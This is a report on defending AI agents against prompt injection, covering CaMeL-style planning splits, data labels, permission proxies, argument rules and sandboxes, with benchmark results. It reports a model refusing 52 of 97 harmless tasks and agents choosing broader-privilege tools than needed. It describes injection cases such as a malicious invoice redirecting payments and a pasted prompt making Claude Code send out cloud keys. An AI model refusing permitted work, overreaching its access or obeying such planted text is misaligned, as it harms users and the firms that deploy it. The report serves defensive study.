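In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which implements this design by having the planning model write a program.

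Suppose the employee asks the email assistant to pay this morning's invoice from a supplier called Northgate Paper and to tell the supplier that the money is on its way. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
supplier = find_contact("Northgate Paper")
message = search_mail(sender=supplier.email, date="today")
invoice = reader(message, fields=["amount", "account"])
send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
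send_mail(to=supplier.email, body="Your payment is on its way.")
```

The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes the whole program at this point.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It looks up the supplier in the firm's contacts, searches the mailbox and stores the result as `message`. The planning model never reads it.
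3. The reading model receives the message and returns an amount and an account number. If the message also asks for a copy of the mailbox, the reading model has no tool with which to send one.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter applies the firm's policy to the amount and the account number, taking into account where they came from.
5. If the policy allows the payment, the interpreter sends it and then emails the supplier. The address comes from the firm's contacts and the wording from the planning model, so the invoice can't change either.

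The invoice can't add an action to this program. But if the planning model had written alternatives, such as one payment method for overdue invoices and another for the rest, the invoice could still influence which one ran. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the split also doesn't protect the values passed to each action. Without a policy at step 4, the assistant would pay an attacker's account if the invoice listed that account's number.

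Two studies tested CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) used the original benchmark. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used a version in which one agent delegates work to several specialised agents, each running CaMeL. They set no policy on values, so their figures show the effect of the split alone. The table gives results with and without CaMeL.

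| Model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% → 84.4% | 1.5% → 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

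CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the three older models in the table completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Hu and colleagues allowed the planning model three attempts instead of the usual ten, which lowered its score somewhat. They put the original paper's figure at about 35%.

The newer models lost much less, probably because they write better programs. But the result for Claude Fable 5 is uncertain. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even when no attack was present, perhaps because it associated the benchmark's setting with attacks. The table's completion figures exclude those tasks. Of the remaining 45, it completed three fewer with CaMeL than without it.

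Most of the losses occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before it had any data. If Northgate's email gave the amount in an attachment, the program above would fail, whereas an ordinary agent would open the attachment. The planning model also needs each tool's output format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions.

A complete split is even less suitable for open-ended work. Hu and colleagues gave agents software bugs to fix and treated the bug reports as untrusted. An ordinary agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, but the agent fixed none when the model that read the reports could pass nothing to the model with the tools.

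Their own system, Twin Agent, relaxes the split between the agent that reads untrusted text and the agent that acts. Before each action, the first can send the second a short hint, which a detector screens. With hints limited to 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, and let 0.1% of attacks succeed. On Slack tasks, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

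Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the software bugs and reduced attack success from 97.0% to zero. When the researchers tailored attacks to its design, 11 of 232 succeeded. Twin Agent therefore completes more tasks than CaMeL but lacks CaMeL's guarantee. It also cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent on this work.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) also gives the planning model some outside information. A gateway stores the full invoice and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. Separate software checks the exact action before carrying it out. With GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate fell from 31.48% to 0.64%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

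CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when several agents work together, which explains the few successful attacks in the table. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by keeping instructions and outside data in separate fields whenever one agent calls another. No attack then succeeded on any of their five models, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

Deployers can build any of these designs around a hosted model, because the designs need only ordinary model calls and software that the deployer controls. They can't add them to a finished agent product, because the vendor decides what the model reads. The designs also take considerable work, as someone has to describe the tools' outputs, write the policies and handle the tasks that the design can't complete.

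### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's policy check depends on knowing where each value came from. Security researchers have long studied this problem as information-flow control, in which software labels data and passes the labels on to anything it computes from that data.

Systems for agents usually keep two labels. A confidentiality label, *c*, records how restricted the data is, and an integrity label, *i*, records how trustworthy its source is. In the simplest version, *c* is 1 for private data and 0 for public data, while *i* is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data. A value computed from *n* inputs gets the most restrictive combination:

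*c* = max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) and *i* = min(*i*₁, …, *i*ₙ)

A tool call may go ahead if the confidentiality level *c* is no higher than the recipient may receive and the integrity level *i* is no lower than the tool requires. If the assistant summarises a private medical note, the summary is treated as private too, and the software will stop the assistant from emailing it to an outsider. The software doesn't have to check whether the summary's wording contains personal data.

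The integrity label protects the payment by marking the account number on Northgate's invoice as untrusted, because the email came from outside. A payment tool that requires trusted input will reject that invoice, but it will also reject every genuine invoice that arrives by email.

Girrens and Wang measured how label checks affect task completion in SPA, an agent that, like CaMeL, writes its whole plan before it reads any outside data. They tested it on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4 nano. Without label checks, the planning method stopped all but four of the 949 attacks (0.4%). Adding the checks stopped those four but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The label check stopped about 53% of runs, mostly because the plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input.

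This comparison probably undervalues the labels. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, earlier evaluations of these defences focused on attacks meant to make the agent take extra actions, which separate planning already prevents. Labels matter most against attacks that supply false values, such as the wrong account number.

A deployer can recover some of the lost tasks by letting software raise a label after a specific check. For instance, the software can mark the account number as trusted if it matches the firm's record for Northgate. Girrens and Wang suggest such checks as future work, along with separate labels for each field and different requirements for each argument of a tool.

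The software can also ask a person to approve the action instead of rejecting it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that labels reduce the number of actions people have to approve, a benefit that counting completed tasks misses. They measured the share of consequential actions that an agent could securely take without approval. An agent that considered the labels when planning could take more of these actions on its own without completing fewer tasks.

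*Flowsh* (2026) applies labels to an agent's command line and requires approval for commands that might leak confidential data or overwrite protected files. In tests with nobody available to give approval, no attack succeeded, and agents using it completed more tasks than those using the other defences that stopped every attack.

Labels tend to spread too widely. A language model mixes everything it has read, so cautious software has to give the model's output the labels of all its inputs. After the assistant opens one outside email, everything it writes in that conversation may count as untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and keeps only their labels. Combined with a rule that blocked consequential calls based on untrusted data, it stopped all 34 attack calls in a test on AgentDojo. Because it relies on an estimate, it can drop a label that it should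 have kept.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the influence of untrusted data spread but limits its effect. A model that reads untrusted data drops to the privileges of the data's source. The main agent can keep its own privileges by having a subagent read the data instead, and the subagent can still use any tools that the lower privilege level allows.

Labels must also follow decisions. If a program pays only when an email contains the word "urgent", the payment depends on the email even though none of its text reaches the payment tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about such systems. For one plan that answers an email, CaMeL-style labels prevent the reading model from leaking private notes in the reply. But labels that follow only data aren't enough for every plan. The proofs don't address CaMeL's strict mode, which is intended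 to cover decisions. The study also found that refused requests can reveal private data to an attacker who sees their arguments, but not to one who sees only which tool the software refused.

Deployers can add labels without access to the model's weights, provided their software handles every value that passes between the tools and the model. They have to choose the labels and policies themselves, and a mistake can block safe work or allow an attack. The method is hard to use with agents that operate a screen, because applying a policy to a click usually requires knowing what is under the cursor.

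### How much depends on the model

Attack success also varies widely between models with no added defence. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 72 scenarios, ten times each. It withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which had commissioned the evaluation. The attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing credentials.

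Each product ran with and without its own added layer. Claude Code's layer, auto mode, consists of the probe on tool results and a classifier that reviews the agent's actions. Codex's layer is an automatic review mode.

| Model | Attack success without the layer | Attack success with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

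Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts without the layer and 42 of 720 with it, a reduction of about 69%. The choice of model mattered more than the added layer in this test, since GPT-5.6 Sol with its layer was still far more vulnerable than the Claude models were without theirs.

The results can't show whether the layer helped the Claude models. If all three faced the full 720 attempts, a 0.09% success rate means about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if the layer did nothing, a second run would have about a one-in-seven chance of producing no successes, assuming the attempts were independent.

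The comparison between companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model tested but may have suited some better than others. The two layers are different products, and OpenAI had released a new version of its layer by the time Anthropic published the results. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

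A single benchmark can also make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks. They cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested.

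## Permission limits on tool calls

The harm a model can do depends on what its tools and accounts allow, however well it resists planted instructions. Permission limits restrict that access, and they apply equally whether the model proposed a call because of an attack, a careless request or its own mistake.

Such rules usually aim to enforce least privilege, the principle set out by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 that a component should have only the rights its job requires. For an agent, the job is the user's current task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts any action beyond the minimum that a request requires as privilege escalation. The paper acknowledges that this minimum is usually unknown in advance, so whoever writes the rules has to estimate it.

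An agent that logs in with an employee's credentials has far more access than its task requires. To pay an invoice from Northgate Paper, for example, it needs to search the mailbox once, make one payment and send one email, but the employee's login might open ten years of correspondence and allow payments to any account. The employee has the same access, but reads one message at a time and decides what to copy elsewhere. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) that an agent can go through every record it can reach, and that whatever it reads can influence its next tool call.

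A deployer can issue narrower credentials to an AI assistant. With OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, it could let the assistant read email but not delete it. The mail server still can't distinguish requests for messages the task requires from requests for other messages, because both arrive with valid credentials.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

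In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether capable agents limit themselves to the permissions they need, using 544 simulated tasks. In each task the agent had six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. For instance, to answer a question about a calendar, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens emails and files.

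The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent had five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted the tasks in which the agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

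Tool errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A firm with reliable tools would therefore probably see lower rates. All eleven models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.

Instructions to prefer narrow tools and to retry before moving to broader ones reduced the unnecessary use of broad tools, but they helped less once tools had failed. General safety training was unreliable. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at reducing that use worked better. A deployer that can't train the model can still remove the broad tool or restrict the calls it accepts.

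### A boundary around each tool call

Millstone and colleagues call their design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. It places the rules in a proxy, a program between the agent and the systems it uses. The agent can't change the rules, and every call and response has to pass through the proxy. A permitted call goes through six steps:

1. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call. The agent can't set this identity itself, so it can't pose as another agent with wider permissions.
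2. A connector, written for one particular system, translates the call into an action on a type of resource, such as "list" on "email message". Rules can then refer to a message's sender or folder as well as to the name of a tool.
3. The proxy looks for matching rules. Every call starts as denied, and only a rule from the owner of the data can make it eligible to proceed. A separate set of rules for the particular agent can narrow the owner's permission but never widen it.
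4. The proxy reshapes the request. It can add conditions to a search, reduce the number of records or remove changes that the agent may not make.
5. The proxy sends the request to the mail or payment system, using a credential that the agent never holds.
6. The proxy filters the response. It removes forbidden records, then forbidden fields, and masks sensitive text such as access keys before the model receives anything.

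Reshaping and filtering let an assistant do work that a yes-or-no rule would have to refuse. If a supplier's message contains both an invoice and a password, a filter can mask the password and let the assistant read the invoice.

### How the rules combine

When several rules match a call, the strictest decision wins. The possible decisions are to deny the call, hold it for an outside decision, or permit it. Once an owner's rule has made the call eligible, the outcome is

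decision = min(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), where deny < hold < permit

and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the decisions of the matching rules. Other restrictions combine in the same spirit. A record must meet every condition, the lowest limit applies, and a field must be on both the owner's and the agent's lists. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order of the rules makes no difference and an added restriction can't give the agent more access. A new permission from the owner still can.

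Suppose the assistant looks for this morning's invoice by requesting up to 500 messages from Northgate Paper. The firm's rules might combine as follows:

| | Assistant's request | Data owner's rules | Rules for this assistant | What the proxy allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Search the mailbox | Permit | No further limit | Permit |
| Messages | From Northgate | Not marked confidential | In the invoices folder | From Northgate, not confidential, in the invoices folder |
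| Maximum number | 500 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Fields | All | Sender, date, subject, text | Sender, date, text, attachments | Sender, date, text |

The proxy removes attachments because the owner's rules don't list them, even though the assistant's own rules do. The added conditions must also apply to the whole request. If the assistant had asked for messages "from Northgate or from the personnel department", the invoices-folder condition would have to apply to both sets of messages. A connector that can't guarantee this should deny the search.

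When rules conflict, the proxy applies the strictest decision. If the owner permits payments to registered suppliers but the assistant's rules hold any payment above $1,000, the proxy holds a $2,400 payment to a registered supplier. If another rule denied payments to recently changed accounts, and the supplier's account had recently changed, the proxy would deny the payment.

### Testing the boundary

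Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified public version of the proxy on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. They used 71 tasks and four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5 and its mini version) and two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Running every task three times in each of 17 set-ups gave them 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with and without the proxy, all of which had six rules on handling data in their prompts.

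A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

| Share of trials | Prompt rules alone | Prompt rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested work completed | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Completion fell while safe completion rose because completion counts every trial in which the agent did what the user asked, even if it made a forbidden change. The agent completed the task in a way that didn't qualify as safe in about 57% of all trials without the proxy and about 2% with it.

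The proxy also made some tasks impossible by design. The rules required it to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two more, and the public version can't resume a held call. Agents completed none of these 12 tasks. They completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the proxy altered a request or response, and 90.0% of the five that it should have left alone. If agents without the proxy completed the 12 blocked tasks at their average rate, they account for about 13 of the 18 percentage points by which completion fell.

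The table gives every trial equal weight, so a scenario with many similar tasks counts for more. The main statistical analysis compared the same tasks with and without the proxy and gave each group of related tasks equal weight. By that measure, completions that were both safe and useful rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2), and failures fell by 41.2 points.

The study is better evidence of how well the proxy prevents failures than of how often it would obstruct ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks in which the rules would usually have to intervene, and the five tasks without intervention are too few to measure obstruction. Two language models judged whether the agents had completed the work, and they agreed in 87.2% of cases. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system.

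Much of the proxy's advantage comes from acting before the agent reads protected data or makes a change. Adding written rules to the prompt reduced exact disclosures in answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. When a separate model reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies, 58.6% of trials still failed. By the time the reviewer received a reply, the agent had already read the data or made the change.

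Controls on whole records were not enough either. Alone, they prevented failures in 46.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing individual fields raised this to 69.4%, and masking other fields and restricting changes raised it to 88.6%. When sensitive text was also masked, no trials failed, but masking relies on recognising patterns and could miss a secret in an unfamiliar format.

Even with all the controls active, agents sometimes inferred hidden information. In 1,065 such trials, four answers contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agents had worked out each address from the person's visible name and the usual format of the organisation's addresses. In another trial, an agent inferred hidden information from the number of records its searches returned. A firm that hides a field therefore has to consider whether an agent could infer it from the remaining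 fields.

### Rules on individual arguments

The simplest permission rule is a list of tools that the agent may use. It fails when the right call and the wrong one use the same tool. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, give an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks an agent to raise a standing rent payment after a notice from the landlord, while an attacker wants the agent to redirect a different standing payment. Both changes use the same tool, so the list must allow both or neither.

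The researchers measured how much unnecessary access a defence leaves open. For each of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, they generated calls that the task didn't need and asked whether the defence would allow them. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the wrong file to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money:

share left open = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded calls

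A defence that blocked ten reads of wrong files but allowed one payment to a stranger would leave 27/37, or 73%, open. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels on these calls, and the other labels depend on the rules the researchers used to generate them.

A list of exactly the right tool names for each task left 35.5% open. A list that also fixed the right arguments left 0.2% open. The researchers took both lists from the benchmark's own solutions, which no deployer has. Four systems that had to work out permissions for themselves left between 8% and 13% open, depending on the system and the model behind it. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, the results were:

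| System | How it sets permissions | Share left open | Harmless tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Policies check where each value came from | 9.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes rules on tools and arguments, then updates them | 10.3% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | A model writes an access policy once per task | 11.1% | 85.6% → 50.5% |

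The shares left open are too close to rank the four systems reliably, but the systems clearly differ in how much they reduce task completion. Progent completed as many tasks as the undefended agent, while AC4A's completion rate fell by 35 percentage points. When the researchers froze Progent's first set of rules instead of allowing updates, the share left open rose from 10.3% to 16.1%.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe how to check arguments in more detail. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a permission for each expected call, and ordinary software enforces it. An argument can have a fixed value from the request or a trusted record, it can come from a named field in an earlier tool's output, or the agent can choose it freely. For the Northgate payment, the permission might be:

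- **recipient:** the account in the firm's supplier records
- **amount:** the total in the message that the mailbox search returned
- **number of uses:** one

A payment to any other account fails the check, and so does a second payment of the same invoice. If the agent needs a step that isn't in the plan, a separate model reviews the proposed step and can add a permission for it.

ToolFence stopped every attack on a Qwen3-Max agent in AgentDojo, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. To find out which parts of ToolFence mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time in a harder test with Llama 3.3 70B, where attackers could also plant text in the agent's memory.

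| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

The argument checks provided much of the protection. With a fixed set of rules, the agent was about as safe as with the full system, but it completed fewer tasks than with no defence because the initial plan often left out a legitimate step.

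Adding permissions during a task is risky because the reviewing model can approve one that is too broad. Attacks spread over many steps still succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-Max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. Checks on a value's origin also fail when the wrong value comes from an approved source. In another test, five of 285 unauthorised calls passed all the checks, and all five came from a task in which the user's request named the attacker's account.

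### Rules that remember earlier calls

The daily cap on the email assistant needs a record of earlier payments. If *T* is the amount already sent to a recipient today, *x* the proposed payment and *L* the cap, the software allows the payment only if

*T* + *x* ≤ *L*

If the cap is $10,000 and $7,500 has already been paid, the software allows a payment of $2,000. It then blocks a further $1,000, which would bring the total to $10,500. Two assistants working at once could exceed the cap if both read the total as $7,500 and then each paid $2,000. To prevent this, the software has to check the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step.

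A limit on the number of tool calls needs a rule for calls that fail. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language that counts a call against its limit before the tool runs and doesn't restore the use if the tool fails. This prevents a repeat of an action that succeeded despite an error message, but it can also block a legitimate retry. ToolFence restores the use if it can confirm that the call had no effect, and otherwise keeps it reserved.

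Agenra can make a permission depend on several earlier events. In the main example, an agent may send a report to Alice once, and only if the address came from a designated directory lookup and the text came from a program that removes the private fields.

Limiting how many times a permission can be used makes permissions harder to change safely. Suppose the assistant has one permission for a single payment to a courier and another for a single payment to Northgate, and the software checks them in that order and uses the first that fits. The assistant can pay Northgate and then the courier. Now suppose the firm widens the courier permission to cover either company. Paying Northgate uses up the widened permission, and the legitimate payment to the courier then fails because the remaining permission covers only Northgate. The assistant could, however, make a duplicate payment to Northgate.

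Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes. It tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old rules allowed will still work under the new ones. On 51 changes the researchers wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that broke something. The checker can still approve unsafe rules. For example, raising the limit on sending Alice's report from one to two preserves all existing work but also allows a second copy to be sent.

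In live tests, attacks made an unprotected Qwen agent send a private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to none, but so did a simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand. The clearer advantage of Agenra's special language is that software can check later changes to the rules.

Agenra can't enforce a daily cap, because its limits count uses within one task and don't reset after a set time. Millstone and colleagues note that Amazon's AgentCore can apply rules to earlier events and to totals over a time window. Their own production system also has rules on running totals, but their 3,621 trials didn't test those rules.

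### Who writes the rules

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement divides the work of setting limits between teams. The finance department might set the ceiling on payments, while the team that builds the assistant can only lower it. This protects the firm if the builders would allow too much, but not if the finance department makes a mistake. Software can find rules that contradict each other or never apply, but it can't determine whether a valid rule reflects what the firm wanted.

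The rules also depend on accurate descriptions of the tools, because the proxy can't remove a field from a response unless the field's location is specified. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 came with a description of their output format. The firm may have to write the missing descriptions and revise them whenever a supplier changes its software.

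Omitting a rule from a policy can be as serious as writing a wrong one. The first version of Agenra's report policy required the text to be public but didn't require it to come from the program that removes private fields. When the researchers replayed calls recorded in their live tests, this version allowed five calls that would have sent text from the wrong source. Adding a rule on the text's origin blocked all five.

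Language models can draft permission rules from ordinary prose, but their mistakes are easy to overlook because a faulty rule can pass a syntax check and still give access to the wrong people. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports tests in which a model wrote rules directly in Rego, a common policy language. When a policy was meant to forbid something, 62.5% of the drafts were wrong. The model also left out the required condition in 60% of policies that depended on who owned a resource.

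It helps to separate the decision about what to allow from the code that enforces it. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a person reviews a plan of the intended permissions, a model drafts the policy, and a verifier checks the draft against the plan. The resulting policy matched an independently written one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Among the completed runs, every mismatch came from the plan, so human review is most useful there.

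A firm can review a fixed set of rules once, but fixed rules have to be broad enough for every task. Rules that a model writes for each new request can be narrower, but nobody has time to read them all. They can also vary between runs of the same task. When Sharma and colleagues ran AC4A three times on identical tasks, the share of unnecessary access it left open ranged from 9.6% to 13.6%. A reasonable compromise is to let a model write narrow rules for each task within broader limits that people have reviewed.

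Permission rules need their own tests. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends checking that the tests cover every rule, deliberately altering rules to see whether any test fails, and using scenarios from people who didn't write the policy. For the email assistant, the scenarios might include a payment exactly at the cap, a supplier with a new account number, and an email to someone whose approval has expired.

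Permissions that are safe for each agent separately can be unsafe in combination. Suppose one agent can edit supplier records but can't make payments, while another can pay only accounts in those records. Neither could pay a new account alone, but if the first entered a false account for a supplier, the second would send that supplier's next payment there. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes reviewing each agent's abilities in combination with those of the agents it can influence through shared files or direct messages. The method maps these connections and marks those that could have serious effects, using a threshold that the firm sets. Parisel illustrates it on a model organisation, so its value in a real company remains untested.

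## Sandboxes, network limits and withheld credentials

A permission rule checks a tool call's name and arguments. This works well for a payment but badly for a command line, because a command can start programs that act without further tool calls. When an agent runs a project's tests, for example, the test code can open files and contact other machines. Containment limits what the agent and any programs it starts can reach, using a sandbox, a list of approved network addresses, and an environment without passwords or access keys.

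### A cap on the damage

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that one failure could do. If an agent carries out *n* tasks, each has a probability *p* of going badly wrong, and one failure can cost at most *D*, then

expected loss ≤ *n* × *p* × *D*

Better training and better detectors lower *p*, while containment lowers *D* by capping it. Like a permission limit, the cap holds whatever causes the failure, even if *p* is close to 1. Suppose the email assistant pays invoices from a separate account that holds $20,000 and has no overdraft. It can then lose at most $20,000 before somebody refills the account.

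A check that relies on a model can't provide such a cap. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An operating system applies its file-access rules the same way every time, although the rules can still contain mistakes.

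Anthropic and government agencies disagree about how much damage to risk. At Anthropic, agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access. The agencies are writing partly for operators of critical infrastructure, who have more to lose than most firms. Anthropic argues that organisations also give up more by not using agents as the agents become able to do the work of a person or a team.

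### Three ways to confine an agent

Anthropic's engineering account from May 2026 describes a different arrangement for each of three products.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. A container is a group of programs with its own view of the files and the network. This container and its files disappear when the session ends, so a destructive command can ruin little beyond that session's work. However, Claude can't access the files on the user's computer or keep a workspace from one day to the next.

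Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container. Anthropic adds gVisor, software that handles most of a program's requests before they reach the kernel. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, gVisor adds almost no delay to pure calculation but can make work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower.

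Claude Code has to work on a developer's own files, so Anthropic built a sandbox for the user's machine. Anthropic's current documentation describes how it handles a command:

1. Claude Code starts the command inside the boundary, together with any programs that the command starts.
2. The operating system checks each attempt to use a file. By default, the command can read most of the computer but can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.
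3. The command has no direct route to the network and has to go through a proxy, which compares the requested address with a list. The list starts empty.
4. If the address isn't on the list, the command waits for a decision, usually from the user.

The sandbox limits what a command can do, so Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking first. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

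Anthropic doesn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to judge whether a command is safe, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the real computer, the one the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

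In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the software that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It also moved local connectors outside, partly because some of them need to reach other programs on the computer, so the virtual machine no longer limits local connectors.

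| Arrangement | What one failure can damage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary container | The current session's work | Start-up time, no lasting workspace, no access to the user's own files |
| Sandbox on the user's machine | The project folder, and the secrecy of any readable file if data can get out | Little delay, but the user has to judge exceptions |
| Virtual machine | The shared folder, plus whatever the connectors reach | Starting a whole machine, and less visibility for security software |

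A deployer that builds its own virtual machines can reduce start-up time by using Firecracker, a program for running very small ones. Firecracker can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

These arrangements do little to limit an assistant that works entirely through email and a bank. It could run in a perfect sandbox and still pay the wrong supplier, because the payment happens on the bank's computers. The limit on the damage it can do has to come from the permissions and balances of the accounts it uses.

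### Why the pasted prompt needed file and network limits

In an Anthropic exercise, an employee pasted a stranger's prompt into Claude Code. One step of the prompt was to copy a file of cloud access keys to an outside address, and the agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Checks on whether the agent was following the user's wishes could not detect a problem, because the user had entered the prompt. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

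Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would work in this case. Blocking the agent from either opening the key file or contacting the outside address would have stopped this theft, but a firm needs both limits. An agent without network limits could send out any other private file it can read, and one without file limits could alter other software on the machine to get network access.

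The sandbox's default settings would have protected the employee only weakly. Commands can read credential files unless someone blocks access to them. The outside address would not have been on the approved list, but Claude Code would normally have asked the employee whether to allow it, and the employee had already trusted the prompt. An organisation can lock the list so that the proxy refuses any other address without asking.

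Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and local connectors run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these together, the deployer has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

### When data leaves through an approved address

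Claude Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list of approved destinations. An outside party showed Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list, so the attack succeeded even though every part of the sandbox worked as designed.

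Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permission to use every function at that address, rather than just as a place the agent may contact. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that forwards a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the session's own token. The check has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

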